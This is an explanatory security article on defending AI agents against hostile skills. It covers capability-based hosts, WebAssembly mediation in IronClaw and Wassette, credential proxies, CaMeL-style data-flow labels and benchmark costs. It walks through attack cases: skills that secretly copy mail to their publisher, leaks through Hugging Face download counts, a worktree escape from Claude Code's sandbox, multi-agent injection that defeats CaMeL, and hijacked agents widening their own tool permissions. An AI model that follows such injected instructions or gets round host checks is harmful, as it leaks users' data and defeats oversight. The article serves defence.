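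The holder of a capability can also wrap it in something weaker. A host with full access to a mail account can create an object that can only send an invoice, and give the skill a reference to that object. The skill can't get from the wrapper to the account behind it. If the host disables the wrapper, the skill's reference stops working at once, and nobody has to change the account's password.

Tymshare later built an operating system, KeyKOS, on these principles, and the formally verified seL4 kernel uses them today. The operating systems on most laptops don't work this way, so a host that wants capabilities for its skills has to add them.

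### One call, step by step

Suppose a small company has a skill that sends invoices through an online mail service. The host gives the skill's code one function, send_invoice, and each call to it goes through seven steps. The documentation for IronClaw, the security-focused agent from the sandbox tests, described similar steps for web requests from its WebAssembly tools before its developer rebuilt the agent in July 2026.

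1. The skill makes a typed request. It supplies an invoice number and a short covering note. It doesn't supply the customer's address, the mail service's address or a password.
2. The host checks the request against a schema, which describes the form each value must take. The invoice number has to be a whole number, and the note has to be text below a certain length. This check rejects malformed requests but can't detect dishonest ones.
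3. The host applies its policy. It might confirm that the invoice exists and is still unsent, and ask the user about an unusually large amount. IronClaw compares the web address with a list that can specify the site, the path within it and the method, such as fetching or submitting data. It also rejects any address with a username and password inside it, because two programs can disagree about which site such an address leads to.
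4. The host adds what the skill must not have. It looks up the customer's email address in the company's records and takes the mail token, which proves to the mail service that a request comes from the company's account, from its own encrypted store. An IronClaw tool can ask whether a secret with a certain name exists, but it can't read the secret.
5. The host sends the message.
6. The host filters the reply. The mail service might return account details or even repeat the token, but the skill only needs to know whether the message went out. IronClaw's tools make many kinds of web request, so it can't reduce every reply to a yes or no. It scans replies for patterns that look like secrets, and such a scan can miss a secret in an unfamiliar form.
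7. The host logs the request, its decision and the result. IronClaw records the time of every credential use. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents keep simple log files that a malicious skill can overwrite, and they recommend storage that only the host can write to and that accepts additions but no changes.

The order matters. Because the policy check comes before the credential, a request that the host refuses never involves the token.

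Step 4 is weak in IronClaw's version because a settings file for each tool lists which secret goes with which site. A hostile publisher could write that file to pair the company's mail token with the publisher's own server, and if nobody checked the file, the host would send the token there. IronClaw's documentation advises administrators to review the file before they enable a tool. It would be safer for the host to set the pairing when the user first stores the token, so that no package could change it.

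### Why the code can't go around the host

The seven steps achieve nothing if the skill's code can contact the mail service directly, as an ordinary Python script can. WebAssembly prevents this by making a program depend on the host for files and connections. A program must list every outside function it calls as an import. The host supplies the imports when it loads the program, and if one is missing, the program doesn't start. The program also can't jump to a function elsewhere in the host's memory, because it can call only its own functions and those the host has passed in. If the math-calculator skill had been a WebAssembly program loaded without a network function, line 32 would have had no way to call one.

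IronClaw's tools could call six functions, and the host checked permissions on every call.

| Function | Permission it needs | What the tool gets |
|---|---|---|
| log | None | An entry in the execution log |
| time_now | None | The current time |
| workspace_read | A list of folders | The contents of one file |
| http_request | A list of sites, paths and methods | The reply, after the scan for secrets |
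| tool_invoke | A list of other tools | The other tool's result |
| secret_exists | A list of secret names | Yes or no |

There was no function for running a shell command or writing a file. A new tool had none of the four permissions until someone granted them. IronClaw started a fresh copy of the tool for each call, so nothing stayed in memory between calls. By default, each copy could use up to 10 megabytes of memory and about a second of computing, and had to finish within 30 seconds.

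The riskiest entry after http_request is probably tool_invoke. A tool that can't use the network might call one that can, which would make the second tool a confused deputy. Whoever grants this permission has to consider what the tools can do together.

WebAssembly components, a newer form of these programs, also have typed interfaces, which describe every function and the kind of value it accepts. The runtime therefore performs the simplest part of step 2 automatically. However, types restrict only a value's form, so a function that accepts a customer's email address as text will also accept an attacker's.

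### Wassette

Microsoft released Wassette in August 2025 to let agents use WebAssembly components as tools. It is an MCP server that downloads components from the kind of registry developers use for container images and offers their functions to the agent. In a reply to Ralph (2025) in *Lo-pri announcement wastage*, Yosh Wuyts, who wrote the announcement, said that Wassette translates a component's interface into JSON Schema, the format MCP tools use to describe their inputs. A component's author therefore doesn't have to write anything specific to MCP.

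Components start with no access. In Microsoft's demonstration, a user asks GitHub Copilot to summarise a blog post using a component that fetches web pages. Copilot must first get the user's permission for the component to contact the blog's domain. Wassette stores a separate policy for each component next to its program file, according to Microsoft's *Permission System Design*.

The weak point is that the agent can change the policy. Microsoft's *Managing Permissions* recommends that users grant access by asking the agent, which then calls one of Wassette's built-in tools. A model that has followed a malicious instruction could call the same tool. Copilot would ask the user to confirm, but on a host that approves every action in advance, the agent could widen a component's access without anyone reviewing the change. Microsoft's announcement also suggests that users who run into trouble tell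 the agent to "please fix the permission errors", which leaves the agent to decide how much access to grant.

Wassette doesn't always keep secrets from components either. One of Microsoft's examples allows a weather component to read an access key from an environment variable. The component could then send the key to any domain it has permission to contact, whereas an IronClaw tool would never have received the key.

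Microsoft no longer seems to be developing Wassette much. In June 2026, GitPedia's *Wassette* listed version 0.4.0, from 4 February, as the latest release, and the project's own description still warned that it was not ready for production. Ecosyste.ms recorded early that year that Microsoft had not archived the repository, so the project was not formally closed. Four months without a release doesn't prove that Microsoft has abandoned it, but a company should treat Wassette as a demonstration of the design and not trust it with a mail account.

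### IronClaw before and after its rebuild

IronClaw's developer, NEAR AI, released version 1.0 on 27 July 2026 and version 1.4 a month later. The *ironclaw-v1.0.0* release notes (2026) describe 1.0 as a complete rebuild, and NEAR AI no longer publishes the old program. The six functions above and the test results from Pirch and colleagues, who used version 0.24.0, describe the old design.

The old design left a large gap because tools on MCP servers did not go through the route from host function to allowlist to credential, which only WebAssembly tools used. NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v0.28.0* release notes (May 2026) list groundwork for the rebuild that sent web requests from both kinds of tool through one shared exit. NEAR AI's *Introducing IronClaw 1.0* (2026) extends the principle to everything the agent does. The part that decides on an action is separate from the part that carries it out,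 and every action must pass a single checkpoint, the "guard". NEAR AI argues that a protection built into the guard covers every action, including those of tools added later.

That is the right aim, but a checkpoint protects users only once developers have connected everything to it. Version 1.1, released ten days after 1.0, introduced an optional sandbox for ordinary programs. NEAR AI disclosed in its *ironclaw-v1.1.0* release notes that the sandbox's list of permitted network addresses and its limits on shell commands were in the code but "unwired", so turning on the sandbox did not enforce them. Version 1.4 added a proxy for each user's sandbox that keeps credentials out of the sandboxed code, according to NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.4.0* release notes (2026). This gives ordinary programs some of the protection that the old design reserved for WebAssembly tools.

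### The invoice skill in three set-ups

Suppose the company has 300 customers and 12 invoices to send today. Its mail token lets the holder read the mailbox as well as send messages, and the publisher of the invoice skill has turned hostile. The harm the skill's code can do depends on how the company runs it.

In the first set-up, the code runs as a script with ambient authority on an employee's laptop. It can read the invoices, the mail token and everything else the employee can read, and send any of it anywhere. It can also install a program that keeps running after the invoices have gone out.

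In the second, the script runs in a container that holds the invoices, the customer list and the mail token. A proxy allows connections only to the mail service. The employee's other files are now safe, but the script can use the token to read years of correspondence, or to tell all 300 customers that the company has a new bank account. It can also email the token to its publisher through the one service it is allowed to contact. The publisher can then use the mailbox from another computer until the company notices and cancels the token.

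In the third, the skill's code is a WebAssembly component. The host starts it once for each of the 12 invoices and gives it the customer's name, the amount and the due date. The component writes a covering note and calls send_invoice. The host finds the customer's address, attaches the invoice from the company's records and sends the message with a token that never leaves the host.

| A hostile version can | Ambient authority | Sandbox holds the token | Host holds the token |
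|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Every file the employee can read, the token and the mailbox | All invoices, the customer list, the token and the mailbox | The details of one invoice at a time |
| Send | Anything, to any address on the internet | Any message to anyone, through the mail service | One covering note to the customer on record |
| Keep | The token, copies of files and a program on the laptop | The token and copies of whatever it has mailed out | Nothing, if the host discards the component after each call |

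The third set-up still allows fraud, because the component can write in its note that the bank details have changed, and 12 customers might pay a thief. The company could restrict notes to approved wording, or have an employee read all 12 before they go out. That review is realistic, while nobody could monitor everything the script might do in the other two set-ups.

Most of this protection comes from how little send_invoice can do, rather than from hiding the token. If the host instead offered a general web request like IronClaw's, permitted the mail service and added the token to each request, the component could read the mailbox and write to anyone without ever learning the token. Limiting the component to the path for sending mail would stop it reading the mailbox, provided the service uses separate paths for reading and sending. It wouldn't restrict the recipients, because they are in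 the request body and IronClaw's list covers only the site, path and method. IronClaw's default limit of 60 requests a minute would barely help, since a hostile component could reach all 300 customers in five minutes. Because the component never learns the token, the publisher would at least lose access as soon as the company removed the skill.

The narrow function also shifts some of the risk to the customer records. If the agent or another skill can change a customer's email address, the host will send the next invoice to the new address. The host has to control changes to those records as carefully as it controls the token.

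### What the design assumes

A skill must have no route to a resource except through the host. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle complete mediation in 1975. Pirch and colleagues compare agents with operating systems to show how far agents are from meeting it. On a Unix-like system, almost every attempt to read stored data goes through one system call, so the kernel can check it in one place. An agent, by contrast, may read the same file with any of several shell programs or with a tool that came with a skill. A malicious skill might also replace a trusted helper program, so that the host runs the attacker's version instead of the original. Pirch and colleagues recommend that hosts fix the set of tools in advance, record where each came from and check its inputs.

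A typed interface can appear to mediate a skill's access without doing so. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (Peilivanidis, 2026) cites Saltzer and Schroeder in support of Skillware, a format that replaces prose skills with tested Python functions. The model chooses a function and fills in its inputs, and the software rejects inputs of the wrong type, which should prevent many mistakes. However, the Python code runs inside the host's process, so a hostile function would have the same access as the host.

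Skillware's safeguard for irreversible actions has a similar problem. A function that transfers money won't run unless its inputs include "confirmed: true". The model fills in those inputs, so a prompt that gets the model to make the transfer could also get it to add the confirmation, although Peilivanidis describes the check as immune to persuasive prompts. A reliable confirmation has to go from the user to the host through a channel the model can't write to.

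The interfaces also have to be narrow. A host that mediates every call but offers a function for running any shell command gives the skill back nearly all the access it would have had without mediation. Whether an interface is narrow enough is a matter of judgement that no runtime can check.

Finally, the host itself has to be correct, since it holds all the secrets and does everything the skills can't. Even careful software can fall short. In Wasmtime, the WebAssembly runtime behind both Wassette and IronClaw, a component's own memory may be strictly limited, but the component can use up the host's memory by requesting, for example, a very large batch of random numbers. The Bytecode Alliance's *wasmtime v40.0.4* release notes (2026) announce limits on such requests. To avoid breaking existing products, Wasmtime leaves the limits off until each host's developers set them. An attacker who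 used up the host's memory could crash it, though that alone would not reveal any secrets.

Convenience features can open other routes into the host. IronClaw 1.4 can accept remote SSH logins if an administrator enables them. NEAR AI warns that anyone who logs in this way has the full identity of the running agent, so someone who stole the login key could bypass the guard.

### What it costs

Most existing skills would need rewriting because their scripts won't run in WebAssembly. In its announcement, Microsoft calls the difficulty of porting existing applications "the biggest barrier to adoption" and promises tools to make porting easier. Publishers who write skills in their spare time have little reason to do this work while the major hosts still run ordinary scripts.

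An easier version leaves scripts unchanged. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends placing a proxy outside the agent's sandbox. The script sends its request without a credential, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the credential, forwards the request and logs it. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt each request to add the credential, and the administrator has to install a certificate that makes programs in the sandbox trust the proxy. Some programs also ignore proxy settings. If the sandbox's direct connection is turned off, those programs fail, which is inconvenient but prevents them from bypassing the proxy.

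The alternative in Anthropic's guide is a custom tool. For example, a tool can accept git commands from the agent and pass them to a service outside the sandbox, where the login details are kept. This avoids decrypting traffic, but someone has to write a tool for each service.

A proxy also handles web requests rather than invoices. To check who will receive a message, it would need to parse the mail service's own format, and writing the code for that would be much of the work of writing send_invoice.

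Designing interfaces takes time and knowledge of the task. IronClaw 1.0 came with 12 extensions from NEAR AI, including Gmail, Google Calendar, GitHub and Slack. A company that uses a less common accounting program has to write its own extension or wait for one. The narrowest interfaces also leave a skill with little to do. In the invoice example, the host finds the customer, attaches the document and sends the message, while the skill only writes the note. That is reasonable for a job the company does every week, but a user who wants an assistant to deal with whatever comes up can't list the necessary functions in advance.

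Each new function adds code to the host, and this code has the authority that the skills lack. If send_invoice has a bug that lets a caller choose the recipient, every skill with access to the function can exploit it. Pirch and colleagues make the related point that, for agents with deliberately small cores, moving features out of the core improves security only if the separate parts have less authority than before.

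The guard may have little effect on how well agents do their work. NEAR AI compared IronClaw 1.0 with other agents running the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and reports that it came first on three benchmarks, including PinchBench, a set of 147 tasks such as scheduling meetings and sorting email, where it scored 93.5%. NEAR AI presents this as evidence that the guard doesn't make the agent less capable. But the scores compare whole products, and the rebuild changed much besides the guard. Isolating the guard's effect would require comparing IronClaw with and without it. The scores do show that an agent with such a guard can handle everyday tasks well.

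Typed functions may also improve a model's performance. Peilivanidis reports that small models with Skillware outperformed leading models without it on complex multi-step tasks, and that input errors disappeared. These are a developer's results for his own product, but a model plausibly makes fewer mistakes filling in two fields than writing a program.

### Instructions that don't go through an interface

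Everything so far applies to a skill's code. On the instruction path, the model makes its own tool calls with any tool the agent has. The invoice skill could include an instruction to forward a copy of every invoice to an outside "auditor". The skill's component can't do this with send_invoice, but the agent may have a general mail tool because the user also wants help with correspondence. That tool call also goes through the host, but the host receives a valid request from an agent with permission to send mail, and nothing in the request shows that the instruction came from the invoice skill.

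In the tests of IronClaw 0.24.0, all seven successful attacks, including the one that sent messages to strangers, came through chat messages to the agent, and none through a skill's code. A boundary around the tools' code couldn't stop the agent from messaging strangers, because the attacker was directing a model that already had the access it needed. IronClaw 1.0's guard covers the model's own actions and asks the user to approve sensitive ones. How much this helps depends on which actions count as sensitive and whether users read the approval requests.

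A host can also give the model itself fewer capabilities. Semgrep points out that an agent connected to separate servers for files, databases, email and a shell can use all four whatever the task. Its article proposes an extension to A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, under which an agent would request access for one task at a time. An agent summarising the first quarter's reports would ask for a few minutes of read access to the folder containing them. The server would issue a token covering only the parts of the request that the policy allowed. If a report contained an instruction to delete all files and the agent tried to obey, the server would refuse because the token didn't cover deletion.

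This proposal has two weaknesses. First, the agent writes its own requests, including the statement of purpose, so a hijacked agent could ask for permission to delete files and give a plausible reason. A policy outside the model would have to reject that request. Second, until the last of three planned stages, servers would accept calls without a token and fall back on ambient authority, so an attacker could have the agent leave the token out.

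The host could apply the same idea to the invoice skill by removing the general mail tool whenever the skill is active. The skill's instructions could then lead only to calls that its code could already make, and the model would have no tool for following the line about the auditor. But if the host restored the mail tool in the same session, the skill's text would still be in the conversation, and the model could follow the instruction then. To prevent this, the host would have to run the skill in a separate context and return only the result, preferably in a fixed form such as a list of invoices sent, because free text could carry the instruction back.

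## Attacks that remain

Suppose a company has set up its agent well, so that skill scripts run in a sandbox with no passwords or keys, and the host holds every credential and performs every access. A hostile skill cannot steal the mail token or connect to its publisher's server. But it keeps the access its job requires, its instructions still reach the model, and the software that confines it may have flaws.

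### Misusing granted access

A mail skill needs permission to send mail, so it can also send the wrong mail. A skill that tidies folders can delete the wrong files. The harmful action needs the same permission as the useful one, so the host can't withhold that permission without blocking both.

An approval that never expires makes this worse. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration from December 2025 in which security researchers ran live ransomware through a skill. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. A sandbox would limit the damage to the folders the skill may write to, but those folders usually hold the work the user cares about.

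Sometimes a vendor can fix the problem because the permission was broader than intended. Claude Code had a list of shell commands deemed safe to run without asking the user. According to an advisory dated 18 August (GitLab, 2025), the list was too broad. Someone who could get text into the model's context could have Claude Code read a file and send its contents over the network without prompting the user. Anthropic delivered the fix by automatic update and forced anyone on a version older than 1.0.24 to upgrade.

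In January 2026, Liu and colleagues found an email skill that secretly copied its publisher on the user's messages. The registries removed it, but any other mail skill could do the same, and there is no equivalent fix for this attack. The best defense is to grant something narrower than "send mail", as the host did with send_invoice, where it looked up the recipient itself. If a skill has to write to people who can't be listed in advance, the host can instead check whether each recipient is allowed to see the data in the message, which requires a record of where the data came from.

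### Leaks through allowed destinations

A list of approved sites controls where an agent's requests go, but a request can carry information even if it uploads nothing. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages had this problem with huggingface.co, a site where people share AI models.

MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-54316, explains that the tool treated all of Hugging Face as approved in advance, including repositories that anyone could create. It fetched their files without prompting the user, and the user's own restrictions on tools didn't apply. Because Hugging Face counts downloads, an attacker who could inject instructions could have the agent request particular files in the attacker's repository and then read a message from the counts. The message could contain anything Claude Code had access to, including files and environment variables.

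The flaw was present from version 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the advisory to 17 June and says that users with automatic updates already had the fix. MITRE's record, published six days later, rates the severity as medium and lists no known exploitation. Download counts transmit data slowly, but they could still be used to leak an access key, which is only a few dozen characters long.

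Claude Code's shell sandbox would not have stopped this attack, because the fetching tool runs outside it. A rule against uploads would also have failed because every request was an ordinary download.

The best defense is for the host to approve exact addresses instead of whole sites, and to choose them without using any secret information. A company can also keep its own copy of the packages and documentation its agents need. It should download them in advance, because a server that forwards each new request to the public site would also pass on the signal. These defenses don't work for an agent that has to browse freely, so the user should keep secrets out of any session in which an agent does so.

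### Instructions that outlast their skill

A skill's text stays in the conversation after the skill has finished, so it can influence every later tool call. For example, a formatting skill might include an instruction to send finished documents to an "archive" address. If the user later asks the agent to email the payroll file to the accountant, the agent could also send a copy to that address. The extra email looks like any other valid request to the host.

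Pirch and colleagues reported in May 2026 that all four agents they tested put trusted and untrusted data in the same context. No patch fixes this, because it is how these agents work. A warning in the standing instructions offers limited protection, since nothing outside the model enforces it and later text can override it.

Starting a new session clears the conversation, but resuming an old session brings it back. The undated flyingpenguin blog post *AI Loading Unsigned Markdown Is a Context-Trust Defect* points out that Claude Code reloads the earlier transcript as trusted history. A skill that can write to the agent's memory files can affect later sessions even if the user never resumes an old one.

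The most practical defense is to run the skill in a separate context, as already suggested for the invoice skill. The skill then can't use what the user said earlier unless the host passes it along, which will make some skills less helpful.

### Files that take effect outside the sandbox

A sandboxed script can write a file that other software runs later. Terminals, build systems and Git run commands stored in files, and so does the host when it loads skills and settings.

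Claude Code had a flaw of this kind in its handling of worktrees, which are extra working copies of a Git project. Intruder, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities, lists it as affecting versions from 2.1.38 until 2.1.163. The host let a worktree use the name that Git reserves for its own data, and let the agent move to worktrees outside the sandbox. An attacker could use this to overwrite files in the user's home directory, including one that the terminal runs whenever it starts. The attacker's code would then run outside the Mac sandbox. The user had to download a malicious project and run Claude Code on it for the attack to work. The fix came in the same release that closed the Hugging Face channel, so users with automatic updates had it by 17 June 2026.

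A new skill can have the same effect as a new startup file because it can run commands when the host loads it. flyingpenguin adds that Claude Code picks up changes to skills during a session, so a monitoring program may have no time to catch the change. The post also says that the sandbox protects the settings file but not skills. Anthropic's documentation now lists the skills folder among the folders sandboxed commands can't change, so the post may describe an older version. However, Claude Code's built-in editing tools don't go through the shell sandbox, so the host needs separate rules to stop them from writing to the skills folder.

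Pinning helps against this attack. If the host loads only skills whose hashes the user has approved, a skill that another skill has written or altered won't load until the user approves it. The host only has to check the hash, not determine whether the skill is hostile.

Hashes don't help with ordinary project files, which the agent is supposed to change. Someone still has to review those files, as in the web app example. The company can also run its tests in a second sandbox that holds no deployment keys.

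### Skills that are harmful only together

An agent may have one skill that can query the company's database and another that can send messages. Even if neither skill can do both and each is reasonable by itself, the agent can carry data from the first to the second. The attacks in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* relied on spreading the harm across skills in this way.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrated the same problem in October with agents instead of skills. One agent could query a database of job applicants, another could send emails and Slack messages, and a third passed work between them. The researchers asked the third agent to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. They had also hidden an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address. The agents sent the colleague the summary and emailed a copy to the outside address.

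Some attacks combine several skills, and reviewers can't easily prevent them by checking combinations in advance. Twenty installed skills form 190 pairs, and an attack can also use three or more. A user can keep skills that read secrets in a different session from skills that send messages, but that rules out any task that needs both. If one session has to contain both kinds, the host must track the data that passes between them.

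### Tracking where data came from

The secretly copied email, the payroll file in the "archive" and the applicants' details all leaked because the host checked each request without tracking where the data in it came from. Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, adds this tracking. The host labels data when it arrives, copies the label to anything made from that data, and checks the labels before any data leaves.

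Several recent systems for agents build on CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. CaMeL uses two language models, an arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. One, the planner, sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program containing the steps of the task. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, and extracts the information the program needs. It has no tools, and the planner never sees the untrusted material, so a hostile web page can't add a step to the program.

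The software that runs the program also keeps two records for each value, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. One lists the value's sources, and the other lists who may read it. A value made from several others has all of their sources, and only people who may read every one of them may read the result. Before each tool call, a policy uses these records to allow or deny the call. For a message *m*, a simple policy would be

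recipients(*m*) ⊆ readers(*m*),

which means that everyone receiving the message must be allowed to read everything in it.

Suppose a policy lets only the customer and the company's accounts department read an invoice. If a skill adds its publisher as a hidden recipient, the host blocks the message, whether the instruction came from the mail skill, from another skill the agent used an hour ago, or from two skills working together. The policy also blocks attacks that change an address without adding a step. If the program takes a recipient's address from an email, the email's author can supply a false one, but the host won't send private data there.

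This policy restricts who receives data, so it doesn't catch a false statement sent to the right person. A covering note with a thief's bank details would pass, because the customer is allowed to read the note. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes two systems that also track whether data is trustworthy. Fides labels data for integrity as well as confidentiality, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive inputs to a tool. A host with integrity labels could require bank details to come from the company's own records.

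Each agent in the job-applicant test was already running CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 in both roles. The attack worked because the coordinating agent inserted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's words and added an email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove more generally that protecting each agent separately can't guarantee that the group is safe if even one tool returns untrusted data and the agents are flexible enough to use one tool's result in a request to another.

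Multi-CaMeL splits every request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of values, which it doesn't. The host rejects any instruction that contains something derived from a tool's output. But untrusted data can still determine which of the planned steps run. If the plan is to send a reminder whenever an invoice is overdue, a false due date can trigger one.

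Skills fit this design badly because CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planner, and a skill is useful only if the planner reads it. If the host treats SKILL.md as untrusted data, the planner can't use its instructions. If the host gives the planner a hostile SKILL.md, the file's author can put the extra email into the plan. The check on recipients still works then, because the host applies it to every call regardless of who wrote the plan. The labels and the policy therefore offer more protection against a hostile skill than the separation of the two models does. The policy has to come from the user or the company, since a hostile author could otherwise add the publisher to the list of permitted readers.

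### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions of CaMeL with five models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They measured how much useful work the agents could still do on 112 multi-step professional tasks from AssetOpsBench. To measure security, they built a separate test with 949 attacked tasks per model.

| | CaMeL off | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
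|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed, average of five models | Baseline | 21.6 points lower | About 25 points lower |
| Tasks completed, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | Baseline | 13.4 points lower | About 14 points lower |

Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL, partly because the planner has to write a program for handling results it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can look at a result before deciding what to do next. CaMeL needed an added description of each tool's output format to work reasonably well.

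*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 survey, reports that CaMeL maintained comparable task performance on AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark for prompt injection. But the larger losses on AssetOpsBench are a better guide for companies that use several specialised agents for long tasks.

Whether CaMeL's protection is worth the loss in completed tasks depends on the model. With GPT-4.1, individual CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, so adding it reduced the number of completed tasks without improving security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt to a model have had some success against every leading model tested.

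These figures are weak evidence about hostile skills. The researchers planted their attacks in tool results and turned off CaMeL's data policies, so they measured the separation of the two models, which is the part that skills undermine. Checking recipients would stop more attacks but also block some legitimate messages, and the test doesn't show how many of either.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examines how labels hinder agents through label creep, in which restrictions spread from one step to the next and never shrink. For example, an agent that has read the payroll file may have to treat everything it writes afterwards as payroll data, even a lunch invitation.

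One study simulated groups of agents working through tasks of up to 20 tool calls and measured the share of calls that involved sensitive data. Sensitive labels spread to some extent in every arrangement, and in a group of five agents they spread further when messages had to pass through intermediaries. With four sensitive calls in a task, the share of calls under a sensitive label was about five percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinator than when agents were directly connected. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the spread. Adding more agents also reduced it, although the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents.

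The simulation shows that a company can't solve the problem just by rearranging its agents, and needs some way to remove labels safely. In the invoice example, the host could return the word "sent" without a label, because it contains nothing private. Removing the label from a free-text summary would be much riskier, since the summary might contain the data the label was protecting. The result can't be used to calculate how many tasks would fail, because the simulation used no language model and a policy wouldn't necessarily block every call with a sensitive label.

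Tracking also takes computing time. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the overhead of existing methods as substantial, which limits their use in agents that must respond quickly. Some systems instead have a language model inspect the agent's log for suspicious flows, but the model can make mistakes, so this approach lacks the certainty of a fixed rule.

### Flaws in the sandbox or host

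All these defences depend on software that can have flaws. In the worktree flaw, the sandbox's rules were sound, but the host gave an attacker a way around them. Plugin4Shell gave attackers a similar way around pins. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw in about six months, five of them critical. The number is high partly because many researchers were looking for vulnerabilities, which attackers can also do.

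AI models are now good at finding such flaws. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title took control of their target in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models developed new techniques and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

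The test targeted a Windows network, so it doesn't measure how easily a model could escape from an agent's sandbox. Some of the network's protections were off, and no defenders were responding. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and AISI had disabled the safeguards that the public versions of the models have.

Even so, the result undermines any design that is safe only if nobody finds a new flaw. Such designs were safer when few people could find one. A hostile publisher can now have a model search a private copy of a popular host for days, then put any exploit it finds in a skill's script. The user's own agent doesn't need to be capable of the attack or willing to help with it. Safeguards on commercial models will stop some publishers, but perhaps not for long. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight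 models, which anyone can download and run, to reach comparable ability during 2027.

Host makers can use the same models to search for flaws, but a fix protects users only once they install it. The Centre advises organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours. A company can patch its host and sandbox that quickly and still wait a few days before installing new versions of skills.

A company should also plan for a script escaping its sandbox. A script that breaks out of a container on a developer's laptop can reach everything the developer can. If the container runs inside a disposable virtual machine, the script still has another barrier to cross, and the machine may hold the data for only one job. A mediating host is a particularly valuable target because it holds the credentials. If they are kept in a separate service, with narrow permissions and short lifetimes, an attacker who takes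 over the host can misuse them for a while but can't take lasting copies. The service should keep its logs where the host can't alter them, so that the company can find out what the attacker did.

### Attacks and defences compared

The table assumes that each defence works as designed, except in the last row.

| Attack | Scanning | Pinning | Sandboxing | Mediation | Data-flow rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
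| Misuse of granted access | Catches some obvious cases | Stops only later changes to the skill | Limits which files are at risk | Strong if each function is narrow | Strong against sending private data to outsiders, weak against false content |
| Leaks through allowed destinations | Weak, since the site is legitimate | No effect | Reduces the number of destinations | Strong if the host chooses the exact address | Strong only if the rules cover the choice of request as well as its contents |
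| Instructions that outlast their skill | Catches some obvious cases | Stops only later changes to the skill | Weak within a session | Limits which tools the instructions can use | Blocks forbidden transfers, but the instructions still influence the model |
| Files that take effect outside | Catches some malicious files | Strong against unapproved skills, no effect on project files | Protects settings, but not the files the agent must edit | Strong for settings, but someone must review project changes | Useful if the labels stay with the files |
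| Skills that are harmful together | Weak if the scanner checks one skill at a time | No effect | Strong only if the skills share no data | Weak if the host checks each call separately | The best reply, at a cost in completed tasks |
| Flaws in the sandbox or host | Catches some known exploits | No effect on the flaw itself | A second, different barrier helps | Fewer functions leave less to attack | No effect once the attacker controls the host |
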